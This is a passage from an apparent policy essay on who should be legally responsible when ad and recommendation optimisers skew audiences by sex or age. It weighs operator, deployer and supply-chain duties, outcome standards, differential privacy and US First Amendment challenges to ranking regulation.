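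These disagreements matter less if each ground for responsibility supports a different duty. A party that sets an objective could reasonably be required to justify it, as an employer might have to explain why it wanted the cheapest applications. A party that can measure an audience could be required to check it, and one that can change the system to correct it. Profit is a weak reason for blame, since a rival advertiser that wins the auctions for women also profits, but it is a better reason for requiring compensation. Cooper and colleagues note that societies sometimes hold people accountable because they have the money or can explain what happened, even if they didn't directly cause the harm.

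### Whoever runs the optimiser

The simplest rule would hold the company that runs the optimiser responsible for every audience it produces. Imana and colleagues considered a case in which skew appears only when an employer asks for applications. They argued that the platform might still have to prevent the skew, because it decides how the algorithm pursues that goal and what data it uses. The platform could also stop offering the goal to employers.

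This rule gives people a defendant they can identify and puts the duty on the company with the data and the engineers. It suits the feed and the assistant well. The operator doesn't have to control the underlying model to carry out this duty. Meta's correction for housing ads adjusted the bids and left the predictions alone. The software company in the retailer's case could likewise pick at random among candidates with nearly equal scores or, if discrimination law allowed it, reserve half the messages for women.

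The rule lets the customer off too easily. An employer that wants to recruit men could upload a list of its male engineers, ask for similar people and leave the operator responsible for the result. It is also not always clear who the operator is. The travel company's agent may run on the supplier's servers, but the travel company gives it instructions and can switch it off.

### Whoever puts the system to work

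The other simple rule would hold the business that uses the system responsible, as it would be for its staff. That business decided to use AI, it knows what the system is for, and the people affected can usually find it. Reed and colleagues report that data protection authorities have not accepted AI autonomy as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as possible fraudsters, and argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority replied that using such a system and its output carries responsibility.

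The law of agency, which makes people answer for those who act on their behalf, leads to a similar result. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Lior would identify the person behind an AI agent by their involvement, power to supervise it and ability to control its actions directly. The travel company clearly meets the first two tests. It meets the third only partly, because it can stop the agent but probably can't predict which customers the agent will choose.

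An agent with no traceable owner would be harder to fit into this scheme. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents could become too diffuse to have any effect, and suggests ways to hold the AI itself, or someone connected to it, accountable. Each of the four systems here has a company behind it, so these measures would mostly add another party to blame.

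Small businesses have a serious objection to this rule because they can't check what they are buying. Suppose a shop uses the job tool to contact 40 people, and 24 of them are men. A tool equally likely to contact men and women would contact at least 24 men about 13% of the time, so the shop has learned almost nothing about whether the tool favors men. If 1,000 shops got the same result, 60% of the 40,000 people contacted would be men, which chance could not explain, but only the software company sees all 1,000 results.

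*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that software suppliers have sometimes left their customers to manage risks, which can be less effective when those customers lack practical control. Similarly, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a business as the owner of an AI system doesn't by itself make the business responsible for layers it can't control. A shop should therefore have to act on figures it receives, but requiring it to run an audit makes little sense.

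### Sharing the duty and the facts

Reed and colleagues propose a middle course. The business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would also answer for the risks they influence, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Regulators would require companies along the supply chain to share much more information with each other. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funds the project behind the paper, though the proposal to regulate suppliers does little to favour the company.

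In the retailer's case, the model company would report that its model tends to score women slightly lower in tests. The software company would tell the retailer that the tool contacts people in order of score, so a tiny difference can determine who is contacted when the budget is small. It would also report how many men and women were contacted, and the retailer would report who applied. Any of the three could then see the problem, and at least two could easily fix it.

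Model companies object that they can't see how customers use their models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) agrees that a general-purpose model's developer is much further from the eventual harm, and that the boundaries between the companies involved are often blurred. This is a good reason not to hold the model company responsible for every vacancy, but the company should still run tests that need no customer data. For example, it can give the model pairs of candidates who are identical except for sex and publish the difference in scores.

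It may also be the only company able to notice a pattern across employers. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may converge on the same strategies without any agreement between their owners. Suppose ten retailers recruit from the same pool of candidates, and each leaves out 30% of them. If their choices are independent, about one candidate in 170,000 is left out by all ten. If all ten use a model that ranks the candidates identically, 30% of candidates are left out by all ten. Each retailer would see only its own list, so it might not notice the overlap.

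Companies will resist sharing information, mainly to protect trade secrets, and customers may not know what to ask for. British financial regulation has partly solved this problem for outsourced computing. Financial firms must make sure their suppliers disclose developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data. Reed and colleagues found that this led suppliers to offer financial firms special contract terms. A single shop has less bargaining power than a bank, so the law would probably have to bind suppliers of job tools directly.

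*Delegation Rights* (2026) offers a more exact division for agents that act through someone's account on another company's platform. The agent's supplier would be responsible for actions beyond the user's authority and for missing logs, the platform for unfairly excluding approved agents, and the user for fraudulent or unlawful instructions. Each duty concerns a recognisable kind of misconduct. But if the travel company's agent emails 500 customers as instructed and leaves out everyone over 60, it may have stayed within its authority, and nobody gave it an unlawful instruction. The division also needs a duty to check whom an agent leaves out.

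### Rules about the result

A regulator could also set a standard for an ad's audience without asking who caused the skew. This would solve the many-hands problem, because the three companies could no longer defend themselves by pointing to each other's choices. The regulator also wouldn't need to understand the model. The American settlement on housing ads set targets of this kind.

Such rules suit messages about things the law guarantees equal access to, such as jobs, housing and credit. They make little sense for most of a feed, since nobody can say what share of a knitting video's viewers should be men. Reed and colleagues suggest judging AI by whether it does at least as well as a human would, but that is hard to apply here because no human picks an ad for each person from thousands of candidates. A better baseline is the group eligible to receive the message, including people who seldom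 open the app.

Strict standards also tend to soften. Reed and colleagues observe that once a regulator publishes guidance, following it usually protects a company from severe penalties, so an absolute duty becomes closer to one of due diligence. A fixed numerical target is less likely to soften this way than a general duty to be fair, but a company can still game it, as the gaps in the housing targets showed.

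Someone also has to know who was in the audience, which may require sensitive data. This objection is weak for sex and age, which platforms such as Facebook already report to advertisers, but strong for religion and health, which most companies have no good reason to record. Companies that hold the data need to publish only totals. Imana and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to published figures so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. If nobody holds the data, regulators cannot enforce a rule about results and have to test what the model responds to instead.

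Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors carefully produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. A duty to measure skew therefore has to apply to everyone who can measure it, with lighter penalties for those who find a skew and correct it.

### Is ranking protected speech?

In the United States, companies may answer that the government can't regulate their ranking at all. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, defends this view in *On Algorithms, Expression, and the First Amendment* (2026), arguing that the Constitution protects the use of algorithms to edit and curate content.

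A federal court in San Jose took the opposite view of a California law on children's feeds. The law, SB 976, requires sites to keep children off personalised feeds unless a parent consents, and limits use to an hour a day by default, according to Masnick (2026), *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*. Google, TikTok and Meta asked the court to block it, but the judge refused in August 2026 (MediaPost, 2026, *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that the judge considered such feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech.

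Masnick objected that this protects a platform when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one. MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026) reported that in September the dean of Berkeley's law school and other professors told a federal appeals court that the First Amendment also protects judgments about "whether individual messages fit together in a specific compilation". Their argument is stronger when a company ranks posts by what they contain, for example by promoting news and demoting violence, than when software only predicts who will keep watching. But the mirror comparison isn't quite right either, because the company decides what to reflect. A feed built to maximise viewing time will differ from one built on what users say they value.

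Companies that use the speech defence lose Section 230's protection under the appeals court's reasoning in the TikTok case. The *Pittsburgh Press* ruling also weakens the defence for job ads. The type of legal requirement matters too, because an order to rebuild a feed interferes with what people see, while a duty to count how many men and women were shown a vacancy leaves the ranking unchanged.
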